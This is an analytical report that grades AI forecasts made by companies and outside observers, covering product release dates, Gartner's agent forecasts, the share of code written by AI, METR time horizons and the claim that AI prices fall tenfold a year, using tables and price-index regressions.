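| Amazon, September 2023 | Free preview of the new Alexa for anyone with an Echo | End of 2023 | Missed. All American customers had access in February 2026 | About 8.5 |
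| Microsoft, September 2023 | Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office software, on sale to large businesses | 1 November 2023 | Met | 1 |
| Apple, June 2024 | Personalised Siri | About June 2025 | Missed. Released in September 2026 | 2.3 |
| Salesforce, September 2024 | Agentforce, a service for building business agents, on sale | October 2024 | Met | About 1 |
| Salesforce, September 2024 | One billion agents on Agentforce | End of 2025 | Almost certainly missed | More than 1 |
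| Amazon, February 2025 | Early access to Alexa+ begins | "In the next few weeks" | Met in March 2025 | About 1 |
| Apple, March 2025 | Personalised Siri, second date | About March 2026 | Missed. Released in September 2026 | 1.5 |
| Apple, June 2026 | Siri AI released to the public | Autumn 2026 | Met in September 2026 | No more than 1 |

Four of the eight promises were met, but the list is hand-picked, so it doesn't show how often such promises are met in general. The companies kept the promises that were a few weeks or months away and involved products that outsiders were already testing or would soon be able to test. Microsoft had been testing Copilot with large customers for months before it announced a release date. The makers of humanoid robots also did best when they promised more of something they were already building.

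Gruber describes Apple's delays as very unusual because the company normally announces products only when they are ready. The exceptions he lists include the first AirPods, which slipped from October to December 2016, and the AirPower charging mat, which Apple announced for 2018 and never sold. Since a company's reliability can vary from product to product, whether anyone outside the company can already use a product seems to be a better guide to whether it will arrive on time than the company's name.

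Salesforce's promise of a billion AI agents depended on wide use, which no company controls. By December 2025, the company had signed about 18,500 deals for Agentforce. Reaching a billion would have required an average of about 54,000 agents per deal.

### Gartner's forecasts

Gartner made two widely repeated forecasts about AI agents in the summer of 2025. It is a technology research firm that sells advice to companies that make or buy agents, but it doesn't make them itself.

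Gartner (2025) forecast in August that, by the end of 2026, 40% of enterprise applications would include "task-specific AI agents". It put the share at the time below 5%. Later in the same press release, it makes the weaker forecast that "up to 40%" of applications will include such agents "by 2026", which would be correct even if the share reached only 12%.

Gartner also revised the release on 5 September. The headline forecast originally said "by 2026", which could have meant the start of the year. The original also said that agents *will* bring in about 30% of revenue from enterprise application software by 2035, which Gartner changed to say that they *could* in the best case. In a version preserved by the news site IT-Online, "almost every" enterprise application would have a simple assistant by the end of 2025, but the revised text says "most". All three changes made the forecasts easier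 to meet, though they may have been honest corrections.

The August forecast is also hard to reconcile with one from June, when Gartner (2025) predicted that 33% of enterprise software applications would include agentic AI by 2028. Together, the forecasts imply that fewer applications would include agents in 2028 than at the end of 2026. Perhaps Gartner meant something more demanding by "agentic AI" than by "task-specific agents", or became more optimistic over the summer. Gartner did not explain the difference in either release.

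With less than four weeks left, nobody outside Gartner can say whether the 40% forecast will come true. Gartner published no list of enterprise applications, so there is no agreed total to measure the 40% against. It's also unclear whether an agent counts if it is an optional extra that few customers buy. Gartner warned that sellers often relabel ordinary assistants as agents, and estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agentic AI were genuine. A count based on marketing would probably pass 40% much sooner than one based on the strict criteria of the AI Agent Index.

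An outsider could still run a reasonable test by fixing a definition of an agent, drawing a random sample of a few hundred business applications from a public catalogue and checking each one against the definition. The estimate would be useful, though Gartner could fairly object that it had meant something else.

Gartner's other forecast, also from June, was that "over 40% of agentic AI projects will be canceled" by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value and weak control of risks. That deadline is still a year away. The threshold and deadline are clear, but it's unclear whether the 40% refers to projects under way in June 2025 or to every project started before the deadline. The second group would have a lower cancellation rate because it includes many young projects that nobody has had time to cancel.

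Companies also have little reason to announce cancellations. The only survey in the release was a poll of 3,412 Gartner webinar attendees about how much their organisations had invested in agents. Of those polled, 61% said their organisations had invested at least a little, but the poll did not measure cancellations. Checking the forecast properly would have required listing the projects at a representative group of firms in 2025 and following them until the end of 2027.

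Even if correct, this forecast would be less damning than it sounds, because a rate of just over 40% is not far above the one Standish found for ordinary software projects in 1995. The 40% forecast for applications could also come true, because software sellers could add agents to their products while their customers abandoned many of the agents they had tried to build themselves.

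## Were forecasts of what AI models could do too early or too late?

Developers' forecasts of very broad abilities, such as writing nearly all software or being smarter than any person, have mostly been too early. OpenAI met a narrower goal on time, though only by its own measurements. Outside forecasters came close on several test scores for 2025, but some then underestimated progress in 2026.

| Speaker and date | Wording | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 | Slip factor |
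|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, March 2024 | AI "will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Missed. In January 2026 Musk still put it in the future | More than 1.5 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, March 2025 | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" in "three to six months" | September 2025 | Missed for software in general, arguable for Anthropic's own | More than 2 in general |
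| Amodei, same talk | In twelve months "we may be in a world where" AI writes "essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | Not reached in general, but hedged | More than 1 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, October 2025 | "An automated AI research intern by September of 2026" | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's definition and measurements | About 1 |
| Altman, same post | "A true automated AI researcher by March of 2028" | March 2028 | Open | None yet |
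| Musk, January 2026 | AI that "might" be "smarter than any human by the end of this year" | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | Open, with no agreed test | None yet |

### Whose code does AI write?

Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He made his forecast on 10 March 2025 in an interview, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2025). He expected programmers to keep deciding what the software should do and whether its design was secure, so the fact that they still have jobs doesn't count against his forecast. However, he didn't specify whose code the forecast covered.

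If he meant software in general, he was far too early. Shortly after the six months ended, The Information asked Claude to grade the forecast. Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI had generated 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of industry surveys is weak evidence, but better figures from 2026 also put the average far below 90%, more than a year after the forecast. In DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026), developers at more than 400 companies reported that AI wrote 51.9% of their code in the second quarter of 2026, up from 27.4% a quarter earlier. DX credits better models and company mandates for the jump. The sample had also changed, since DX had surveyed more than 500 organisations in the first quarter, and some developers may exaggerate because their managers want them to use AI.

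RedMonk, an analyst firm, got a much lower number by counting only code changes that were recorded as written by AI. These made up less than 1% of about 24,000 changes to 15 important infrastructure projects in the first half of 2026. Developers often use AI without recording it, so this is a minimum.

Amodei defended the forecast in the autumn of 2025, saying that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some of its partners, although it applied to many teams "not uniformly". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* checked this claim in October, using his public remarks and private conversations with employees. It estimated that AI wrote about half of the lines of code that Anthropic accepted into shared codebases, though a minority of teams had reached 90%. If single-use scripts also count, the share for the whole company was probably closer to 90% than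 to 50%.

Anthropic later reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The true share may be higher, because Anthropic can't trace the origin of every line and some of the code not credited to Claude is auto-generated. Its leaders' estimate of 90% or more includes scripts and experimental code.

| Code counted | AI's share | Verdict on 90% by September 2025 |
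|---|---|---|
| More than 400 companies | 51.9% in the second quarter of 2026, by developers' own estimates | Missed |
| Everything merged at Anthropic | About 50% in October 2025, more than 80% in May 2026 | Missed |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including throwaway scripts | Nearer 90% than 50% in October 2025 | Perhaps met |
| Code merged by certain Anthropic teams | About 90% in October 2025 | Met |

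Most people who heard "the code" would have taken it to mean all software, or at least all the finished code at a company. The forecast was wrong on both readings. If the AI-written share of Anthropic's merged code reached 90% in May 2026, the slip factor for the company was about 2.3.

Anthropic's staff have also informally claimed higher figures than the company has published. Boris Cherny, who heads its coding agent, said in January 2026 that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-generated (Fortune, 2026). Four months later, the official figure for merged code was "more than 80%". Scripts may explain the difference, but the gap supports Redwood Research's advice to trust a precise figure in a company document over an executive's passing remark.

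### Did OpenAI get its research intern?

In an October 2025 post, reproduced in timkellogg.me's *Bluesky Thread* (2025), Altman called the two research systems "internal goals" and warned that "we may totally fail". He wanted the intern to run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, but he did not define "intern". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the system was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

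On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of building an AI research intern. It defined an intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. When OpenAI restated the goal, it left out the GPUs mentioned in the original version.

By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. This measures only effort, since an agent can run all day without producing anything useful. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at researchers' real tasks. The success rate generally rose between January and July, but people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Udinmwen (2026), in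 *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported from a November OpenAI update that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, and failed 75% of complex coding tasks that involved inference.

These results don't contradict OpenAI's claim, because a human intern needs supervision too. It seems fair to score the goal as met on time, though OpenAI set the goal, defined it and graded the result. Someone judging only by Altman's original wording could reasonably have required the AI to work more independently.

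The goal for March 2028 is harder. According to Fortune (2026), the automated researcher would be able to choose its own research questions. OpenAI says high-level planning is still a minimal part of what its agents produce. The company reports strong progress toward the goal but has published no test for whether it has been reached.

### Smarter than any human

Along with his March 2024 forecast, quoted in Inquirer's *Elon Musk: AI will be smarter than humans in 2025* (2024), Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than all humans combined by 2029. In an interview that April, he expected AI smarter than any one person "around the end of next year" (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). He also gave a looser date in the same interview, "probably next year, within two years" (BusinessLIVE, 2024), which allowed him until April 2026.

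By January 2026 Musk said that such AI might arrive by the end of that year and "no later than next year", according to Lokmat Times' *Elon Musk forecasts AI will be smarter than all of humanity collectively*. He had also moved his date for AI surpassing all of humanity to within five years, or about 2031. His later statements therefore show that the 2025 forecast failed.

People may never agree on whether his current forecast was right, because he hasn't said which abilities count. AI now does better than nearly everyone at competition mathematics, which could loosely be called "smarter than any human". But if the phrase means matching the best person at every kind of thinking, the tests of judgement described below show that AI had not done that in November 2026.

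In March 2025 Amodei made his most ambitious forecast, that in two to four years models would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields and able to do anything a person can do on a computer. He was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that this would happen between March 2027 and March 2029. In 2026 he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that progress had gone about as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there". An error of two years is large for a forecast of two to four years.

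### What outsiders expected of 2025

*AI 2027* is easier to check than most developers' statements because it contains many numerical predictions. AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the scenario, found that progress was slower than predicted overall, but the results for individual predictions vary a lot.

The scenario's worst miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real bugs from public software projects. It predicted that the top score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model got 74.5%. Models reached 85% by April 2026, according to a table in *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026), and 97% by July. The prediction was therefore several months too early, and soon after models reached 85%, the test had little room left to measure improvement.

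The scenario predicted that the leading company would have revenue of $18 billion a year, close to the roughly $20 billion OpenAI reached. It was too early in expecting a company to be worth $500 billion by June 2025, which OpenAI reached in October. Its written descriptions mostly held up, including that agents would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable, and that assistants for personal errands would struggle to find users. It overestimated the leading company's advantage over its competitors, putting it at three to nine months, while the authors later estimated the real gap at two months or less.

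One grade depends on which version of the forecast is used. The length of coding tasks that AI could finish grew 0.66 times as fast as the published curve predicted, but an error had made that curve steeper. Growth was 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the corrected model. The second comparison is a better test of the model, but the announcement should be judged against the published curve because that is the one readers saw.

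The authors also thought in early 2026 that AI was speeding up AI research less than the scenario had predicted. They had expected a speed-up of 1.9 times by the end of 2026, which may turn out to be close. In November a heavily redacted study by METR suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

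AI Digest, a publication that explains AI trends, ran the survey of 421 forecasters whose question about persuasion was never resolved. The participants were mostly junior, and 73% said they had worked on or studied AI. Half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, so they were not a cautious crowd. Epoch AI compared their median answers with the results:

| Question | When asked | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
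|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software bugs | 55%, soon 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics with checkable answers | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
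| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The median forecast was almost exact on two of the five tests, too high on one and too low on two. People who underestimated the Cybench score often hadn't extended the existing trend, or thought companies would avoid publishing a high hacking score. The revenue error was larger, partly because the starting figure was out of date. But even someone who started from the true $6.4 billion and assumed it would triple would have forecast only $19 billion.

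The survey's three other questions about OpenAI's risk ratings have been resolved, and all three ratings rose. The median forecast probability of a higher rating was 60% for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for helping to create biological and similar weapons. Answering 50% every time would have given a slightly smaller average squared error than these forecasts did, though three questions are too few to prove much. On weapons, Epoch AI mentions another study in which biology experts and superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, also drastically underestimated how much AI could help.

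### How long a task can AI finish?

METR times people on software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes about half the time. By Anthropic's account of these results, the best Claude model could handle tasks that take people about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. The horizon had been doubling every seven months and now doubles about every four months. METR put the horizon of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, about the longest its tasks could measure.

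Even Ajeya Cotra, who came third among the 421 people in the AI Digest survey and has since joined METR, underestimated this growth. On 14 January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, she gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Within two months a new model reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. If the horizon doubled every four months from there, it would pass 60 hours by the end of the year, well beyond her 80th percentile.

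Cotra also warned against taking the 12-hour estimate literally, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks and had estimated, not measured, how long many of them take humans. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A forecast of how fast the horizon will grow is therefore much easier to grade than a forecast of a specific horizon, such as 24 hours.

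Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid early growth may reflect the similar difficulty of these shorter tasks more than improvement in the models.

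Forecasts were even further off on what models can do without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, *Think Fast* predicted that this time horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and put it at 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Its follow-up, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, found that OpenAI's model was probably already at 15 to 40 minutes in 2026. The model may have reached the end-of-decade level within months of the forecast.

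METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November. It concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the abilities needed for AI research were growing quickly and getting harder to measure. Progress on tasks with checkable answers was still exponential. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America reported.

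Anthropic found a similar weakness. It asked Claude what to do next at 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unproductive path. A second Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated the model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, models did better only about 20% of the time.

### Mathematics

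AI has advanced in mathematics faster than the forecasts were designed to measure. The AI Digest survey's median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but those problems have known answers, and the survey had no question about unsolved problems. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had scored 42 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Cotra's disputed prediction about publishable mathematics had already nearly come true by August, and AI has since solved some of the field's most famous problems.

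These results are unusually good tests of a forecast because each one settles an open question with a proof that a computer can check. Forecasts about other sciences are harder to grade. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) gave only partial credit to a 2025 prediction that agents would make a meaningful scientific discovery from start to finish, because people disagreed about whether the reported discoveries mattered.

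Success in mathematics also doesn't imply equal ability elsewhere. Developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which works best when a program can check them. Programs can often check proofs and code, but not a decision about which research project to fund.

### Are tests easier to forecast than the economy?

There is only limited evidence that AI developers are good at forecasting test scores and bad at forecasting economic effects. None of the developers' forecasts in the table at the start of this section named a test score, so there is little to compare. Amodei recalls that in 2019 he and his colleagues predicted models would earn billions of dollars within five years. That would be an accurate economic forecast, but the evidence that they made it is his own recollection.

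Outsiders' results are mixed. AI Digest's forecasters did better on tests than on revenue, which they underestimated. *AI 2027* came close on revenue but missed badly on the coding test. The State of AI Report did about equally well on research, where 10 of its 18 predictions (56%) were full hits, and on industry and investment, where 8 of 15 (53%) were.

The claim is better supported if "economic effects" means productivity instead of revenue. *Who is using AI to code?*, by Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions by American programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub, but that programmers' output had risen by only 3.6%. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* dates the 29% figure to the end of 2024.

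Anthropic's figures show the same gap. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI, and Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research had guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. So Amodei could have been exactly right about the share of code AI would write and still led his audience to expect far too much benefit for companies.

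Whether a forecast is too early or too late seems more closely related to whether a machine can check the work than to whether the forecast is about a test or the economy. Cotra's underestimate and the surprises in mathematics both involved checkable work, while agents have done worst at choosing goals and judging which ideas are worth pursuing. OpenAI's intern only had to carry out well-defined tasks, but the company's automated researcher will need such judgement. Delivering the intern on time is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI will deliver the researcher on time.

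## Does the price of a given level of AI fall tenfold a year?

The best-known claim by AI makers and investors about prices is that the price of a given level of AI falls tenfold every year. This is about right for the cheapest model that matches a recent test score. Across the whole market, prices adjusted for quality have fallen more slowly, by a factor of roughly 1.7 to 3.4 a year. The claim is wrong for most individual models, because makers seldom change a model's price after releasing it.

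A tenfold fall is a fall of 90%. Annual rates that look similar as percentages can lead to very different prices within a few years. A price of $10 that falls 90% a year reaches 1 cent after three years. At 71% a year it reaches 24 cents, and at 40% a year it reaches $2.16.

### Who made the claim

Appenzeller (2024) claimed in *Welcome to LLMflation* that the price of a given level of AI falls tenfold a year. The article appeared that November on the website of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Appenzeller tracked the price of the cheapest model each month that scored at least 42 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In November 2021, only OpenAI's GPT-3 reached that score, at $60 per million tokens. Three years later, a small model from Meta did so for $0.06, a thousandfold fall, or tenfold a year. For a score of 83, the price had fallen 62-fold since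 GPT-4 came out in March 2023, or about 12-fold a year.

Appenzeller warned that developers might have trained their models on the test questions. He also thought the fall in price might slow, because some of its causes were hard to repeat. One was storing each number in a model with 4 bits instead of 16, which leaves little room for further savings of the same kind.

Sam Altman made the same claim in February 2025, in a passage of his essay *Three Observations* that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. Altman wrote that the cost of a given level of AI "falls about 10x every 12 months". He compared this with Moore's law, which he gave as a doubling every 18 months (about 1.6-fold a year). He gave no end date, so a customer could easily read the claim as a forecast.

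### Did GPT-4's price fall 150-fold?

As an example, Altman said the price per token fell about 150-fold from GPT-4 in early 2023 to GPT-4o in mid-2024. Epoch AI has prices for these models that combine three parts input (the text a user sends) with one part output.

| Model | Date of price | Price per million tokens | Fall since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $37.50 | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $7.50 | 5-fold |
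| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | $0.26 | 144-fold |
| GPT-4o, newer version | August 2024 | $4.38 | 9-fold |

Altman's figure fits GPT-4o mini, a smaller and much cheaper model than the one he named. His example still works if GPT-4o mini was as good as GPT-4, and on some tests it was better. In Epoch AI's data, it solved 48% of a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 23% for an early GPT-4. People who compared chatbots' answers also preferred it. But it scored below GPT-4's 86 on MMLU. The cheapest model to reach that score by mid-2024 was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro at $2.19, a 17-fold fall in price.

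Neither OpenAI model illustrates a tenfold yearly fall in price well. The price fell 144-fold in the 16 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, or about 40-fold a year. At tenfold a year, it would have fallen about 22-fold over those months. GPT-4o's 5-fold fall in 14 months is about 4-fold a year.

### The cheapest model at each score

Epoch AI tested the general claim by tracking the price of models that reached a given score on a test. It used six tests, several scores on each, and prices up to February 2025. For each score, it listed the models that reached it in order of release and kept each one that was cheaper than all the earlier ones. It then fitted a straight line to the logarithms of those prices and calculated the yearly fall from the slope.

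The price falls ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. By this measure, the tenfold claim understated the fall for almost every score. Epoch AI found a median of 200-fold when it used only prices from 2024 onward, but it doubted that the fastest falls would last.

These rates come from short runs of prices. GPT-4 answered 33% of the questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, and the price of that score fell like this:

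| Date | Cheapest model | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

The fitted line falls 40-fold a year, but the first and last prices alone give about 27-fold. Most of the fall happened in the six months to May 2024, and the price then barely moved for seven months. The performance level is also low, because the test is multiple-choice and guessing would score about 25%.

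The 900-fold rate seems to come from the price of reaching a score of 53% on the same test. The trend is based on only four models, over seven months in which the price fell 62-fold, from $7.50 to $0.12. The 900-fold figure is what the fitted line would give if it continued for a year.

Epoch AI left out reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They use so many more tokens than other models that an answer can be expensive even when the price per token is low.

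### What it costs to run a whole test

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, included reasoning models by measuring the cost of running a whole test instead of the price of a token. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on the test by the lowest price any seller charged for them. Their prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. They used three tests: SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix software bugs, GPQA Diamond, and a mock version of AIME, an American mathematics competition.

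Their main results cover only models that were good value when they appeared, so they dropped any model if an earlier one had scored higher for less money. They then fitted this equation to each test separately:

log(Costᵢₜ) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Scoreᵢ) + β₂ × t + εᵢₜ

Costᵢₜ is the cost of running the test on model i at time t. Scoreᵢ is the share of questions the model gets right. The logit of a score is ln(score / (1 − score)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 90% to 95% counts for almost twice as much as going from 50% to 60%. β₁ measures how much the cost rises with the score, β₀ sets the overall level of cost, and εᵢₜ is the variation not explained by the other terms.

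β₂ is the number that tests Altman's claim. It is the yearly change in the logarithm of the cost for a model whose score stays the same. On GPQA Diamond it was about −1.67, and since e^1.67 is about 5.3, the cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year.

| Test | Yearly fall, good-value models | 90% interval | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
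| Mock AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6-fold |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise their result as a 5- to 10-fold fall in price a year. Tenfold lies inside all three intervals, so their data are consistent with Altman's claim. The interval for SWE-bench Verified also includes no fall at all. That estimate is based on 13 prices, and it is the only one of the three for tasks that resemble paid work.

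Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much of the fall came from better algorithms. They used only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because competition among the many companies hosting these models should keep prices close to the cost of running them. The cost of reaching a given score with these models fell about 4.6-fold a year. They then divided by 1.4 to remove the effect of cheaper hardware, which left about 3-fold. Epoch AI's newer estimate is that AI chips' performance per dollar rose 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, and using it gives nearly the same answer.

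"Algorithms" here means everything except hardware, including better training data. The 3-fold figure applies only to the good-value models. Across all open-weight models, the cost of a given score on GPQA Diamond fell only 1.2-fold a year, and the interval around that estimate includes a rise in cost.

### The cheapest way to answer a question

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score by any route, such as a small model that reasons for a long time or a large model that answers at once. On five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, the cost of a given score had fallen 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year.

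The rate of price decline varied less between subjects than in Epoch AI's earlier work. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of the report, gives declines of 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics.

The rate of decline varied much more with how long ago a model had first reached the score. Just after a model first reached a score, the cost of matching it was falling 75-fold a year. Two years later, it was falling 4.7-fold a year. If the rate slows steadily in between, the cost falls about 350-fold over the first two years, compared with 100-fold under Altman's rule. After that, it falls more slowly than under his rule. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge extra for it until competitors catch up.

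Gundlach and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they grouped models by score. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of achieving the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of achieving the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. The highest scores were also the most recent, so the two findings probably reflect the same effect. That effect would also explain much of the range in Epoch AI's results, since the 900-fold trend began on the day its target score was first reached and covered only seven months.

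### Price indices for the whole market

All the measures so far follow the cheapest or best-value models. A hedonic index covers every model on sale, and it can fall much more slowly even when it uses the same prices. Here is an invented market with four models, where ability is on an arbitrary scale:

| Model | Ability | Price in year 1 | Price in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | $1 | $1 |
| B | 2 | $10 | $10 |
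| C | 2 | Not on sale | $1 |
| D | 3 | Not on sale | $10 |

The cheapest model with an ability of 2 cost $10 in the first year and $1 in the second, so the price of that ability fell tenfold. A matched-model index, which follows each model's own price, did not fall, because the prices of models A and B did not change.

A hedonic index of this market falls by half. In the regression, a model with one more unit of ability costs about four times as much as another model in the same year. The average price stays the same from year to year, but average ability rises from 1.5 to 2. That extra half unit corresponds to a doubling of price (the square root of four is two), so buyers get twice as much for the same money.

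The hedonic index falls so little because B is still on the list at $10, although C does the same for $1. If A and B left the market, the hedonic index would fall tenfold as well. An index that weighted each model by usage would also fall faster if buyers had moved to the new models.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) found that quality-adjusted model prices fell by 71%, or 3.4-fold, a year from February 2024 to October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between models. Its hedonic price index weights models by the number of tokens buyers used and adjusts for ability, speed, the amount of text a model can take in, and whether it is a reasoning or open-weight model.

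Price cuts on existing models contributed little to this fall. Zhang and colleagues' matched-model index fell 14% a year, but it rose about 11% a year when they weighted it by use. Two popular models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, had become more expensive after low launch prices. The average price buyers paid per token fell 17% a year, which suggests that they took most of the gain as better models.

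Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a slower fall. Zhu combined 4,605 scores from 64 tests into one scale of ability and joined it to 21,024 listed prices. The regression was

log(price) = α + β × ability + δₜ + error

where β is the extra price of more ability and δₜ is a separate number for each month. The change in δₜ from one month to the next is the change in price for a model of unchanged ability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the index fell about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold. The 95% interval runs from 10% to 59%, so even its upper end is only 2.4-fold.

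The average listed price rose slightly over those 18 months, so the fall in the price of a given level of AI came entirely from better models at similar prices. The fall came in steps, with half of it in February and September 2025. OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano accounted for 43% of the September step.

Zhu's index did not fall between January and July 2026. At tenfold a year, it would have dropped about 74% over those seven monthly steps, but the interval is consistent with a fall of at most 17%. Prices may still have fallen sharply at particular scores, but the typical listed model was no better value in July than at the start of the year, as far as Zhu's scale can measure.

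Small choices about the data can greatly change the estimated rate of decline. The first version of Zhu's paper included August 2026 and reported that prices fell about 52% a year. August was the only month with prices from live web pages instead of archived ones, and this change of source produced much of the extra fall that came from including it. Among the 203 models with prices in both July and August, the median price change was zero.

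### Why the answers differ

The last column of the table gives the number of months a tenfold fall would take at each rate. Altman and Appenzeller said 12 months, so dividing each figure in the column by 12 gives the slip factor for their claim.

| Source | What it follows | Period | Yearly fall | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appenzeller | Cheapest model at an MMLU score, per token | 2021 to 2024 | About 10-fold | 12 months |
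| Epoch AI | Cheapest model at a test score, per token | 2021 to early 2025 | 9- to 900-fold, median 50 | 4 to 13 months, median 7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Good-value models, per test | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold | 12 to 17 months |
| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a score | 2023 to 2026 | 13-fold | 11 months |
| Zhang and colleagues | Models on one marketplace, by use, per token | February 2024 to October 2026 | 3.4-fold | 22 months |
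| Zhu | All listed models with scores, per token | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold | 4.5 years |

The biggest difference between the studies is whether they track the cheapest model or the whole market, as in the invented example. This can't fully explain the gap, because Zhu also tracked the cheapest models. Zhu found that the lowest price per token fell only 1.6-fold a year among models above the median ability of January 2025, and 2.3-fold, with wide uncertainty, among those in the top quarter. Both rates are far below Roodman's 13-fold for an overlapping period.

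Part of that gap may exist because Zhu's method counts tokens instead of answers, so unlike Roodman's, it would miss the saving when a new model needs fewer tokens per answer. The gap may also exist because Zhu's scale combines many tests. A cheap model that is unusually good at science questions can match an expensive one on GPQA Diamond alone, but not on the average of all the tests.

Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task but could not establish that it had fallen. The estimates ranged from a fall of about 44% a year to a rise of about 120%, and every uncertainty interval included zero change. Zhu had only one count of the tokens each model used, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to all earlier months. The data included only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Roodman's report, so they neither confirm nor contradict the 13-fold figure.

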